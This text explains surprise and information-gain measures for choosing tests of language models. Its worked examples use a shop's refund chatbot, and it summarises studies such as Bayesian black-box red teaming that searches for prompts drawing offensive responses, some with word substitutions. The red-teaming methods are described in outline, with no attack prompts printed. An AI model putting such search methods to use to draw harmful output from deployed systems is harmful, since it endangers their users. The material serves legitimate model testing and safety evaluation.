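Novelty rewards also involve a trade-off, because their weights set the balance between finding failures and trying new kinds of prompt. Suppose a familiar prompt has a toxicity score of 0.9 and a novelty of 0, while a new one has a toxicity score of 0.2 and a novelty of 0.5. With a novelty weight of 1, the familiar prompt gets the higher total reward, 0.9 against 0.7. Raising the weight to 2 increases the new prompt's reward to 1.2, so it ranks first although it will probably draw an acceptable response. Hong and colleagues used the same weights throughout but warn that the best values may depend on the model or task.

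Testers can compare each candidate only with similar ones, which avoids setting a single weighting between variety and how bad the answers are. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this local competition. A Welsh prompt would be worth keeping if it drew worse answers than other Welsh prompts, even if the answers to many English prompts were worse still. Methods of this kind are called quality diversity algorithms, and researchers have tested them with both novelty and surprise as the source of variety.

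### Surprise search

Surprise search rewards departures from a prediction. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) illustrates the idea with a card game. If every card so far has been different, a player expects another new one, so a repeated card would be surprising but not novel, while a new card would be novel but not surprising.

They tested the method on small neural networks that steer simulated robots through mazes. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of such networks, scores each one, and produces the next generation by altering and combining those with high scores. Scoring robots by how close they get to the goal often fails, because many get stuck in dead ends near it. Novelty search, an older method, ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing far from where other robots, past and present, have finished. Surprise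 search also ignores the goal, but it rewards them for finishing far from where recent trends would put them:

1. A program groups the robots' final positions in each of the last two generations into clusters and finds the centre of each cluster.
2. It pairs each centre with its counterpart in the other generation and extends the line between them by one more step. The end of this line is the predicted centre for the new generation.
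3. Each robot in the new generation gets a score equal to its distance from the nearest prediction, or to its average distance from the nearest two.

Suppose a cluster moves from (2,0) to (5,0), so the prediction is (8,0). A robot that finishes at (8,0) scores zero, even if no robot has finished there before. One that finishes at (2,0) scores 6, although earlier robots finished there. Novelty search would give the first robot the higher score.

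Gravina and colleagues ran each method 100 times per maze. The table shows how many runs found the goal:

| Maze | Surprise search | Novelty search | Surprise search without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 99 | 93 | 61 |
| Very hard | 99 | 85 | 88 |
| Extremely hard | 67 | 48 | 39 |

In the last column, robots had to move away from the current generation's cluster centres, without extrapolation. (The paper gives both 61 and 62 for this variant on the hard maze.) Comparing the first and last columns suggests that the predictions themselves helped.

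The researchers had tuned the settings separately for each maze and tried more combinations for surprise search than for novelty search, which could have favoured surprise search. But they then fixed the settings and ran both methods 50 times on each of 60 randomly generated mazes. Surprise search succeeded more often in 40% of these mazes and novelty search in 8%, with a tie in the rest. Surprise search was slightly faster, averaging about 71,900 evaluations compared with 76,200 for novelty search.

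A possible explanation is that surprise search can return to places it has already visited, which novelty search discourages. In the maze example, surprise search gives the robot at (2,0) a high score for going back. Gravina and colleagues said in 2017 that they still lacked evidence for this explanation.

A second study produced a different ranking. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018), in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, combined each method with local competition, rewarding robots that finished closer to the goal than their neighbours did. They tested the combinations on 60 new mazes, with 50 runs per maze, or 3,000 in total:

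| Method | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Novelty search alone | 149 |
| Surprise with local competition | 344 |
| Novelty with local competition | 400 |
| Weighted sum of novelty and surprise, with local competition | 451 |

With local competition, novelty did better than surprise, and a mixture of the two did better than either. The best mixture gave novelty a weight of 70%. The choice of mazes may have helped novelty, because the researchers kept only mazes that novelty with local competition had solved at least once in 50 preliminary runs.

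This study also provided indirect evidence for the explanation about returning to earlier positions. Surprise search performed much worse when it was given a permanent record of novel positions to move away from. A tester using surprise to notice changes in familiar behaviour would likewise have to allow repeated tests.

None of these experiments looked for failures in a model that answers questions. To use surprise search on such a model, a tester would have to predict responses instead of positions. For example, the tester could use the model's answers to earlier refund requests to predict which requests in the next batch it will refuse, then look for more requests like the ones predicted wrongly. The maze results show that this kind of search can work, but they don't show how often a surprising answer is wrong.

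### How good the predictor has to be

Surprise search with random predictions did very badly and never reached the goal in the very hard or extremely hard maze. Deviation from a prediction is useful only if the prediction captures something about how the system behaves. A tester who assigns acceptance and refusal a probability of 0.5 each for every request will give every answer a surprise score of 0.69 nats and have no basis for choosing among them.

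A predictor can also be confidently wrong. Suppose the shop extends its returns period to 60 days without telling the tester. If the model correctly accepts a return on day 45, the tester will be surprised because they still expect a refusal. If the model keeps applying the old rule and wrongly refuses the return, the refusal will match the tester's prediction and go unnoticed.

Even a well-informed tester must allow for randomness in a language model's answers. When the model refused the repeated English request after 41 acceptances, its behaviour seemed to have changed. But a model that randomly refuses 5% of such requests has a 12% chance of accepting 41 in a row, so it may have had this fault from the start. Repeating the request 20 more times would help the tester tell an occasional refusal from a new and consistent one.

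## Surprise as a change in the tester's beliefs

When the shop's model refused the repeated English request, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had changed or had always refused a few such requests at random. Bayesian surprise can measure how far the refusal should shift the tester's belief from one explanation to the other, which Shannon surprise can't do.

### Prior, posterior and Kullback–Leibler divergence

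An observer's prior is the set of probabilities they give to competing hypotheses before an observation, and their posterior is the set they give afterwards. To calculate the posterior with Bayes' theorem, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that just before repeating the request, the tester gave a probability of 90% to an old fault that makes the model refuse 5% of such requests, and 10% to a recent update that makes it refuse 80%. The refusal changes these beliefs as follows:

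| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a refusal | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fault | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| Recent update | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.64 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior × ln(posterior / prior)

Here the divergence is 0.64 × ln(0.64/0.10) + 0.36 × ln(0.36/0.90) = 1.19 − 0.33 = 0.86 nats. An acceptance would have scored only 0.05 nats, because the tester already thought the update unlikely. The divergence is zero only if the observation leaves every probability unchanged.

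Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as this divergence. They use logarithms to base 2 and call the unit a "wow", so the refusal scores 1.24 wows. For a continuous quantity such as a failure rate, an integral replaces the sum. The score is then the same whether the tester describes the quantity as a rate or as odds.

Swapping the two beliefs in the formula, so that it measures the prior relative to the posterior, gives 0.64 nats for the same refusal. Itti and Baldi measure the posterior relative to the prior, as does *Mutual Information Surprise*, while Modirshanechi and colleagues measure the prior relative to the posterior. The choice can change how results rank. If the tester had given even a 1% chance to a hypothesis on which the model never refuses, one refusal would rule it out and make the surprise infinite when the prior is measured relative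 to the posterior. From here on, Bayesian surprise means the posterior relative to the prior unless stated otherwise.

Itti and Baldi call their definition of surprise the only consistent one under minimal assumptions. Their argument supports comparing the prior with the posterior, but they choose the Kullback–Leibler divergence for its mathematical advantages, and other distance measures are possible. Barto and colleagues doubt that this definition is the only Bayesian account of surprise, or necessarily the best.

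### Television static

Shannon surprise can stay high long after an observer has stopped learning. Itti and Baldi give the example of randomly coloured pixels, which keep activating simple detectors of colour and motion but soon stop surprising the observer. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the "snow-screen paradox", after the snow-like static on a television without a signal.

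Suppose a screen has 640 by 480 pixels, and static makes each one black or white with equal probability. Even for a viewer who knows the signal is gone, every frame has a Shannon surprise of 307,200 × ln 2, or about 212,935 nats, because nobody could have predicted that exact pattern.

Suppose the viewer gave a lost signal a probability of 0.001 before the static appeared. After the first frame, the viewer is practically certain that the signal is lost, so the frame's Bayesian surprise is ln(1/0.001) = 6.9 nats. The second frame barely changes that belief, so its Bayesian surprise is practically zero. Its Shannon surprise is still 212,935 nats, only 7 less than the first frame's 212,942.

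The shop's 100 random greetings are a small version of the same problem. Any prompt with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a poem, will also produce responses with high Shannon surprise. A tester who investigated the most improbable responses first would read many acceptable answers to prompts like these.

A later article with the same title, by Itti and Baldi (2009), states that only data that substantially change an observer's beliefs are surprising, however rare the data are. An odd result can therefore have no Bayesian surprise. Suppose the refusal contains a typo with a probability of 0.001 under both of the tester's hypotheses. The typo adds 6.9 nats of Shannon surprise but no Bayesian surprise, because it doesn't help the tester decide between an old fault and a recent update.

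Barto and colleagues call this kind of case "very hypothetical", but it exposes a weakness of Bayesian surprise in testing. If the model answered a customer in computer code, that answer might be equally improbable under both hypotheses. This would suggest that the tester's list of hypotheses is incomplete. Bayesian surprise can't show this, because it measures only how probability moves between hypotheses already on the list. A tester who relies on it should therefore also check for results with high Shannon surprise.

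Itti and Baldi tested their definition on human attention. Eight people watched video clips while a device tracked their eyes, and the researchers compared the 10,192 eye movements with six computed maps of each scene. The map of Bayesian surprise predicted the movements best, scoring nearly 20% higher than the runner-up, which marked visual outliers. About 72% of eye movements went to places that were more surprising than average, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at.

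This is good evidence that people look at surprising things, at least when surprise concerns simple features such as colour and motion. The program didn't model what viewers knew about the scenes. The experiment also didn't involve faults, so it can't show whether a tester who follows Bayesian surprise will find more of them.

### Beliefs about failure rates

A tester often wants to know how frequently a model fails on a category of input. The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe the tester's beliefs about this failure rate, θ. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and under it, the next test has probability a/(a + b) of failing. Each failure adds 1 to a, and each pass adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning the tester considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

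Suppose the tester now sees one failure in each of three categories:

| Category | Belief before | Belief after | Estimated failure rate | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, untested | Beta(1,1) | Beta(2,1) | 50% → 66.7% | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| B, almost always passes | Beta(1,99) | Beta(2,99) | 1% → 2% | 4.605 | 0.418 |
| C, fails half the time | Beta(500,500) | Beta(501,500) | 50% → 50.05% | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

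Failures in A and C were equally probable, so they have the same Shannon surprise. But the tester learns a lot from the failure in A because it is the first result there. The failure in C teaches the tester almost nothing, since about a thousand earlier results had already given a precise estimate of the failure rate. The Bayesian surprise is almost 400 times as high in A as in C.

For A, the density is 1 before the failure and 2θ after it, so the Bayesian surprise is the integral of 2θ × ln(2θ) from 0 to 1, which equals ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193. Reversing the direction gives the integral of ln(1/(2θ)) over the same range, which equals 1 − ln 2 = 0.307.

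A pass in category A would also have scored 0.193, because it would have moved the tester's beliefs equally far in the other direction. A high Bayesian surprise means that a result was informative, whether it was a pass or a failure. These scores describe results the tester has already seen, so to use them to choose the next test, the tester has to average them over the possible results.

### How Bayesian and Shannon surprise are related

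The two scores for a failure are connected by a simple equation:

Bayesian surprise = Shannon surprise − the posterior average of (−ln θ)

The term −ln θ is the Shannon surprise of a failure for someone who knows the failure rate is θ. Its average is the surprise that would remain even if the tester knew the rate, because individual results would still be random. In category A the average is 0.5, which leaves 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193. In category C it is 0.6926, so almost all the Shannon surprise comes from randomness rather than the tester's ignorance of the rate.

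Modirshanechi and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for the reverse direction, where Bayesian surprise is the average of −ln θ over the prior, minus the Shannon surprise. For A, this gives 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, as before.

Since −ln θ in the first equation is never negative, the Bayesian surprise of a pass or a failure can't exceed its Shannon surprise. A result that the tester fully expected therefore can't change their beliefs much, though an unexpected one may.

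### Where Bayesian surprise fits in the taxonomy

Modirshanechi and colleagues sort their 18 definitions into four categories according to what they measure:

- Prediction surprise measures how unlikely a result was or how far it fell from a prediction. Shannon surprise belongs here.
- Change-point detection surprise measures how strongly a result suggests that the environment has changed. An example is Bayes factor surprise, which divides the probability of the result under the observer's original prior by its probability under their current belief.
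- Confidence-corrected surprise takes into account how sure the observer was.
- Information gain surprise measures how much the observer's beliefs changed. Bayesian surprise belongs here, as does postdictive surprise, which compares the observer's predictions before and after the result instead of their beliefs about the hypotheses.

They also classify the definitions by how much of the observer's belief the calculation requires. Some definitions need only a best guess of the next result, and others need the probability of the result that occurred. Neither kind can distinguish A from C, because the tester's predictions for the two categories are identical. Bayesian surprise can, but the tester must specify a complete distribution of beliefs.

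*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) proposed the confidence-corrected score. It compares an observer's belief before the latest result with the posterior of a naive observer, who starts with a flat prior and sees only that result. The score is the divergence of the first distribution relative to the second. It is high when the observer held a firm belief and the result alone supports a different one.

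In one of their examples, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. Two of them give the second candidate a 25% chance, but one thinks the first candidate will probably win and the other considers all four equally likely. If the second candidate wins, the Shannon surprise is the same for both, but the confidence-corrected surprise is higher for the colleague who expected the first candidate to win.

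With a flat original prior, one failure in each of the tester's categories gives these scores:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor surprise (a ratio) | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise (nats) | 0.31 | 8.09 | 2.73 |
| Postdictive surprise (nats) | 0.057 | 0.004 | 0.0000005 |

All three scores rank the categories differently from Bayesian surprise, which ranked B first, A second and C last. Bayes factor surprise ranks them as Shannon surprise does. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that these two rankings always match when the original prior makes all results equally probable. Confidence-corrected surprise puts C above A, and postdictive surprise puts A above B.

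### Confident observers

*Mutual Information Surprise* objects that Bayesian surprise makes an observer "stubborn", because each new result has less influence as data accumulate. Its example is the J particle, which lasted unusually long for a particle of its class. That single observation would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been low even though the discovery was important.

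The objection is partly right for the tester. Suppose category B keeps passing until the belief is Beta(1,9999). The next failure has a Bayesian surprise of 0.423 nats, slightly more than the 0.418 earlier. So the first failure after a long run of passes still gets a substantial score. But the score is almost the same after 100 passes as after 10,000, while the Shannon surprise doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 nats.

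A more serious problem arises if an update has broken the model and it now fails every time. The second failure scores 0.23 nats, the third 0.16 and the tenth only 0.05. After those ten failures in a row, the tester still estimates a failure rate of 0.11%, far below the true rate of 100%, even though the falling scores suggest that there is little left to learn. The Shannon surprise of the tenth failure is still 6.9 nats, so it gives a better warning that the model has broken.

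In category C, the tester would not notice even the first failure of such a run. Ten failures in a row score about 0.0005 nats each, or 0.05 nats if the tester scores them as one batch. A model that fails half the time would fail all ten tests in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten.

### Allowing for a change

A tester with a beta belief assumes that the failure rate is fixed, so ten new failures only slightly change an estimate based on 10,000 old results. One remedy is to allow for the possibility that the rate has changed. Modirshanechi and colleagues do this by assuming a small probability, before each observation, that the environment has changed and the observer's original prior applies again.

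Suppose the original prior was flat and the tester gives such a change a 1 in 1,000 chance before each test. A test in category B then fails when the tester's belief about its failure rate is Beta(1,9999). The probability of this failure is 0.5 under the flat prior, which applies if the model has changed, and 0.0001 if it hasn't. The Bayes factor surprise is therefore 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds of a change, 0.001/0.999, gives odds of about 5 to 1 that the model has changed, or a probability of 83%. The Bayesian surprise of this one failure is about 5.5 nats, compared with 0.42 when the tester assumed a fixed rate.

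This largely answers the objection, since a confident observer can still be very surprised if they have allowed for the possibility of a change. Similarly, a physicist who had allowed for an unknown kind of particle would have changed their beliefs considerably when the J particle was discovered.

The drawback is that the tester has to guess how often changes happen. If the tester assumed a chance of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same failure would raise the probability of a change to only 5%. Rare old faults will also cause false alarms, though further tests help. Three passes in a row would lower the 83% to about 33%, ignoring the small chance of another change in the meantime.

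### Correcting for confidence

Confidence-corrected surprise addresses the same objection by making the score increase with the observer's confidence. For a failure in category B, the score rises from 8.1 nats with Beta(1,99) to 17.3 nats with Beta(1,9999). It also requires less computation than Bayesian surprise because the observer can calculate it without updating their belief.

But this correction brings back the problem of television static. In category C, the tester is sure that the model fails half the time, yet every result, pass or failure, scores 2.73 nats, almost nine times the score of the first failure in the untested category A. The newcomer's belief after a single result is vague, so it differs greatly from any precise belief, even a correct one. A tester who followed this score would keep going back to a category they already understood.

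Faraji and colleagues designed the score to guide learning rather than to select tests. They used it in a learning rule and applied the rule to a prediction task and a maze. They report that the rule adjusted the balance between old and new information without being given how often the environment changed. This suggests that the score can help a learner detect change, but it is not evidence that the score finds failures.

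### Measuring a batch of results

*Mutual Information Surprise* proposes measuring learning over several results instead of one. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the output. The tester estimates it from the first n results, then again after m more, and takes the difference. If the difference is above an upper limit, the new results may have revealed a new kind of output or a drop in noise. If it is below a lower limit, the tester may be repeating similar tests, or the system may have become noisier.

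The limits are:

ln((n + m)/n) ± √(2m × ln(2/ρ)) × ln(n + m)/(n + m)

Here ρ is the false-alarm probability that the tester accepts. For 100 old results, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the limits are 0.18 ± 0.44, or −0.25 and 0.62 nats.

The formula assumes that there are far more possible outputs than results, which isn't true of pass or fail verdicts. The paper adjusts the central value in such cases, but a margin of 0.44 nats on either side would still be very wide, because mutual information can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when there are only two possible outputs. Only a drastic change would cross the limits. The score also needs at least two new results, so it can't rank individual tests. It is better suited to monitoring whether a series of tests is still producing information.

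The evidence for the score comes from simulations. In the first set, the system divided a number by 10 and returned the remainder. The score stayed within its limits during ordinary sampling, fell below them when the sampler repeated one input 100 times, and rose above them when a new region of inputs produced new outputs. Shannon and Bayesian surprise gave erratic or hard-to-interpret signals.

That comparison put the older scores at a disadvantage. The researchers used postdictive surprise to represent Bayesian surprise, and they calculated both older scores with a statistical model based on the assumption that outputs vary smoothly. That model was a poor match for the system, because the remainder drops from 9 to 0 at every multiple of 10.

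The second set simulated a map of air pollution, with a new source appearing every 50 time steps. The researchers added a policy based on mutual information surprise to four existing methods of choosing where to measure. The policy could change the balance between exploring new places and rechecking old ones, and it could discard data from before or after an apparent change. Adding it reduced the average error by 24% to 76%. The methods with the policy did better with 10 measurements per step than the original methods did with 25.

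This substantial gain comes from the whole policy, including its rules for discarding data, not from the score alone. Adding the policy to a method that already responded to postdictive surprise gave the lowest error, so the new score supplemented an older one. Neither set of simulations involved searching for failures in an AI model.

### The choice of prior

Testers who agree on how probable a result was can still get very different surprise scores from it. Suppose three testers all give an untested category a 50% chance of failing its first test. The first has the flat prior Beta(1,1). The second has Beta(2,2), which favours moderate failure rates. The third has Beta(0.1,0.1), so they expect the model either to pass nearly every time or to fail nearly every time. If the category fails its first test, the Bayesian surprise is 0.193 nats for the first tester, 0.110 for the second and 0.558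 for the third.

This difference can change the tester's priorities. A failure in category B scored 0.418, so the third tester would rank the untested category above B, while the other two would rank it below B.

Itti and Baldi treat this dependence on the observer as part of what surprise means. That is reasonable for a theory of attention, but less suitable for a development team that has to agree on which failures to investigate. More data would bring the testers' scores closer together. If each tester saw ten failures and ten passes in the category, the next failure would score between 0.020 and 0.024 nats for all three. But scores are highest, and therefore most influential, when there are few results, so more data only partly solves the problem.

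*Mutual Information Surprise* describes choosing a suitable prior as an unresolved problem. Confidence-corrected surprise and Bayes factor surprise share this problem, since both compare the current belief with a prior that somebody has to choose. A tester can make the choice less arbitrary by basing the prior on results from similar categories, or perhaps by using a language model's predictions. They can also calculate the scores with several plausible priors and check whether the ranking stays the same.

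### Large but irrelevant updates

Bayesian surprise measures every change in belief the same way, including changes unrelated to failure. Suppose the tester gives a 50% probability each to the shop's model using British and American spelling. The first reply that contains the word "colour" settles the question and has a Bayesian surprise of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. That is higher than the surprise from the first failure in an untested category or from the failure in category B, even though either spelling is acceptable.

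The tester can avoid this by calculating the score only for beliefs about failure rates, not spelling. But some changes in failure rates also matter more than others. The failure in category B has more than twice the Bayesian surprise of the one in A because it doubles the estimated failure rate, from 1% to 2%, while the one in A raises it from 50% to 66.7%. If each category receives 1,000 messages a day, the expected number of daily failures rises by about 10 in B and 167 in A.

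Postdictive surprise ranks A first, at 0.057 nats compared with 0.004 for B, because it measures the change in the predicted results. That ranking would be better for a tester who wants to predict how many customers will get a bad answer. None of these scores includes the harm a failure would do, so the tester has to weight the scores by harm separately. For example, if failures in A are clumsy greetings and failures in B are dangerous instructions for repairing a kettle, the tester should investigate B first.

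## Choosing a test before its result is known

A tester doesn't know a test's Bayesian surprise until they see the result. To choose the next test, they need to estimate how far its result is likely to move their beliefs. They can do this by calculating the Bayesian surprise of each possible result, multiplying it by that result's probability, and adding up the products. The total is the test's expected information gain.

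In category A, which is untested, a pass and a failure are equally probable and each would score 0.193 nats, so the expected information gain is also 0.193 nats. In category B, where the tester's belief is Beta(1,99), a failure would score 0.418 nats but has a probability of only 0.01, and a pass would score 0.00005. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.418 + 0.99 × 0.00005, or 0.0042 nats.

### Expected information gain as a difference of entropies

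There is a shorter calculation that doesn't require a new belief for each possible result. The Bayesian surprise of a result equals its Shannon surprise minus the surprise that would remain if the tester knew the failure rate θ. Averaging both terms over the possible results gives:

Expected information gain = H(p) − average of H(θ), where H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1−θ) ln(1−θ)

Here p is the tester's current probability of a failure, so H(p) is the entropy of their prediction. The second term is the entropy of a result when the failure rate is known, averaged over the tester's current belief about that rate. The average uses the current belief because the posteriors for the possible results, weighted by the probability of each result, average to the prior.

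| Category | Predictive entropy | Average entropy if the rate were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, untested | 0.6931 | 0.5000 | 0.1931 |
| B, almost always passes | 0.0560 | 0.0518 | 0.0042 |
| C, fails half the time | 0.6931 | 0.6926 | 0.0005 |

Predictive entropy alone can't distinguish A from C. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with the game 20 Questions, where a player has to identify a person by asking questions. In the paper's made-up example, the player is unsure whether the person is European and whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal, and the predictive entropies are 0.97 and 0.89 bits. But someone who knew the person's identity could usually answer the first question and would still have to guess at the second. The entropies that remain once the identity is known are 0.17 and 0.88 bits, so the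 expected gains are 0.80 and 0.01 bits.

Expected information gain also equals the average fall in the entropy of the tester's beliefs about θ. The two are equal only on average, because a single result can leave the tester less certain. For example, a failure in B would raise the standard deviation of the tester's belief about B's failure rate from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

### Learning about a model or finding its failures

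A tester who maximises expected information gain will test A next and nearly ignore B. The expected gain is about 46 times smaller in B than in A, even though a failure in B would be the most surprising result in any of the three categories. If about half the tests in A failed, the tester would run roughly 115 of them before a test in B became more informative.

A tester who wants to collect failures would rank the categories differently. A test in A or C has a 50% chance of producing a failure, and a test in B has a 1% chance. C is therefore as good as A for the next test, although the tester would learn almost nothing from testing in C.

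A tester with either aim would not choose B, but B may contain the failures that matter most. If a failure in B did more than 50 times as much harm as one in A, a tester who weighted failures by harm would start with B. Even then, given the tester's belief, 100 tests in B would have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one failure.

### Testing a system with known states

With some systems, a tester can't go straight to the behaviour they want to learn about. Camilli, Gargantini and colleagues studied this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Exploration in Model-based Testing* (2021), using a home security system as an example. To find out how often the system misses an intruder, the tester first has to activate it and get its sensors working.

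The researchers describe such a system as a Markov decision process, which is a list of states, the actions possible in each, and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action. In the example, an intrusion during monitoring leads to the "detected" state with probability 0.97 and goes unnoticed with probability 0.03.

The tester marks the probabilities they are unsure of and gives each group of them a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For example, suppose that of 1,000 past sensor checks, 970 found no problem, 20 found lost sensors and 10 found too many failures. The tester starts with these counts and adds 1 to the matching count after each new check.

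A program plans the tests by assigning a fixed reward to every marked transition and calculating which actions are most likely to reach one. Camilli and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among the marked parts of the system. The first favours parts that have been little tested so far, the second favours branches likely to lead to greater uncertainty, and the third takes into account how often users will need each part.

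They tested these strategies on three realistic systems and nine artificial ones with up to 10,000 transitions. The strategies estimated the unknown probabilities up to 2.65 times as accurately as existing methods. On the realistic systems, the strategy based on uncertain branches had the smallest error and the highest rate of fault detection, so learning about a system and finding its faults don't always conflict.

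The method assumes that the tester knows all the states and actions, and which probabilities are uncertain. These assumptions are reasonable for an alarm system but hard to meet for a chatbot, which can receive and produce any text. The method does check the first assumption, because the program reports a failure instead of updating the probabilities if the system does something the model doesn't allow.

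### Repeating the prompts that are still in doubt

Testers of language models can usually send any prompt at any time, but they have to repeat prompts because the answers vary. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses beta beliefs to decide which prompt to repeat next. The tester keeps a separate belief about each prompt's pass rate and wants to know how many prompts have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 95%.

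The method picks the prompt whose next result should most reduce the variance of the tester's count, rather than the prompt with the highest expected information gain. Each prompt contributes u(1−u) to that variance, where u is the probability that its pass rate is above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate and an untested prompt has a flat prior. Then u, the probability that the prompt's pass rate is above the threshold, is 0.5, and the variance is 0.25. One pass would raise u to 0.75 and one failure would lower it to 0.25, so either result would reduce the variance by 0.0625, to 0.1875. For a prompt that has passed all nine of its runs, u is 0.999 and the variance is only 0.001, so there is almost nothing to gain from another run. The tester may still not know whether the pass rate is 80% or 99%, but both are above the threshold.

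Kher and colleagues applied the method to four benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 80 prompts on which a judge compared the answers of two models.
- JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests that the model should refuse.
- ALFWorld, from which they took 15 simulated household tasks.
- GAIA, from which they took 27 questions that require web searches.

On the two agentic benchmarks, ALFWorld and GAIA, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average to estimate the count than running every prompt equally often. On MT-Bench, it needed less than half as many. These results come from repeated runs of small, fixed sets of prompts, so they don't show how well the method would work if the tester could run each prompt only once.

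Repeating the runs changed the conclusions substantially. In a single run, the model answered 17 of the 27 GAIA questions correctly. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six.

On JailbreakBench, the method had no clear advantage with a threshold of 95%. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, and it takes many runs to confirm such a high rate. The method therefore kept returning to the same large group of prompts, which is much like running them all equally often. With a flat prior, a tester would need 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate was above 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it was above 80%. Kher and colleagues used a different prior for this benchmark, which would require fewer refusals in both cases. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs.

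JailbreakBench also shows how this aim differs from finding failures. The method used much of its testing budget to confirm that safe-looking prompts were safe. But the results implied a 90% probability that the model refused at least one harmful request less than 2% of the time. A tester looking for failures would want to find that request quickly and then look for others like it.

The method treats every prompt as independent, so it can't look for similar requests. If the shop's model wrongly refuses a return after 29 days, the tester's belief about a request on day 28 stays the same. Kher and colleagues mention that modelling the similarities between prompts could let the result of one inform beliefs about others, but they left this out to keep the method simple.

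### Bayesian red teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, had already used such similarities to search for offensive responses. An automated classifier scored each response from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure. The search used a surrogate model, which predicts how the system under test will respond and takes less compute to run.

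The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts an average score and a standard deviation for each untested prompt from the scores of prompts with similar embeddings. The standard deviation is smaller near prompts the tester has already run. The search begins with randomly chosen prompts, then alternates between fitting the surrogate to all the results so far and running the most promising new batch.

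To decide which prompts are promising, Lee and colleagues used expected improvement, the average amount by which a score should exceed a reference level. A score below that level counts as zero improvement, not as a loss. The following example uses a reference level of 0, the boundary for failure:

| Prompt | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
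| Q | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.084 |
| R | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

Q comes first, even though P has a higher predicted score, because Q's score is uncertain enough that Q could turn out to be a serious failure. R's score is just as uncertain, so a tester who wanted to learn about the scores would find Q and R equally informative. But R is probably harmless, so its expected improvement is only about a twelfth of Q's.

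Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for a single best point, so after finding one very offensive response it would search only for worse ones. Lee and colleagues avoided this by capping past scores at 0 when they set the reference level. They also penalised prompts whose wording overlapped with earlier failures, which plays a similar role to the novelty rewards in curiosity-driven red teaming.

In a second version of the search, a program could also replace words in the prompts. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 prompts that produced an offensive response from BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot:

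| Pool of prompts | Random | Bayesian search | Most offensive prompts first | Search using prompt offensiveness | Search with word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 39.1 |
| Written by OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |

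(Bloom and OPT-66B are language models, and the other three pools are collections of dialogue.)

The basic search was two to thirteen times as effective as random choice. The low percentages for Empathetic Dialogues understate its effectiveness. The pool had about 63,000 prompts and a failure rate of 2.8%, so it contained roughly 1,800 failures, and no choice of 20,000 prompts could have contained more than 9% failures. The search found about 1,400 of the 1,800.

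However, the much simpler method of running the most offensive prompts first, which requires no surrogate, beat the basic search on three of the five pools. When Lee and colleagues also gave the surrogate each prompt's offensiveness, the search did at least as well as the simple method on every pool. The improvement was large for the prompts written by the two language models but small or nonexistent for the dialogue collections.

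The high scores for the version with word changes may be partly misleading. The classifier read the prompt and the response together, so a word change that made the prompt more offensive could raise the score even if the response stayed harmless. Lee and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which every prompt had to be inoffensive by itself. In this test, on the Bloom pool, the search that used word changes and prompt offensiveness found failures with 15.6% of the prompts, down from 41.2% without the restriction but still far more than the 0.6% for random choice.

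A search like this will also tend to find the classifier's mistakes, because it looks for whatever gets a high score. Lee and colleagues acknowledged the risk of false positives and suggested a stricter threshold or some human judgements.

### Why a sample of likely failures needs weighting

To estimate a failure rate from a sample of likely failures, a tester has to correct for their higher chances of selection. Suppose one of four prompts fails, so the true failure rate is 25%. The failing prompt has a surprise score of 3, and the others each have a score of 1. The tester draws two prompts, one after the other, with odds proportional to these scores.

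The failing prompt has a 3/6 chance of coming first. If it doesn't, it has a 3/5 chance of coming second. The sample therefore has an 80% chance of including it, compared with 50% if the tester had chosen two prompts at random. A sample that includes it has one failure in two tests, so the raw failure rate is 40% on average.

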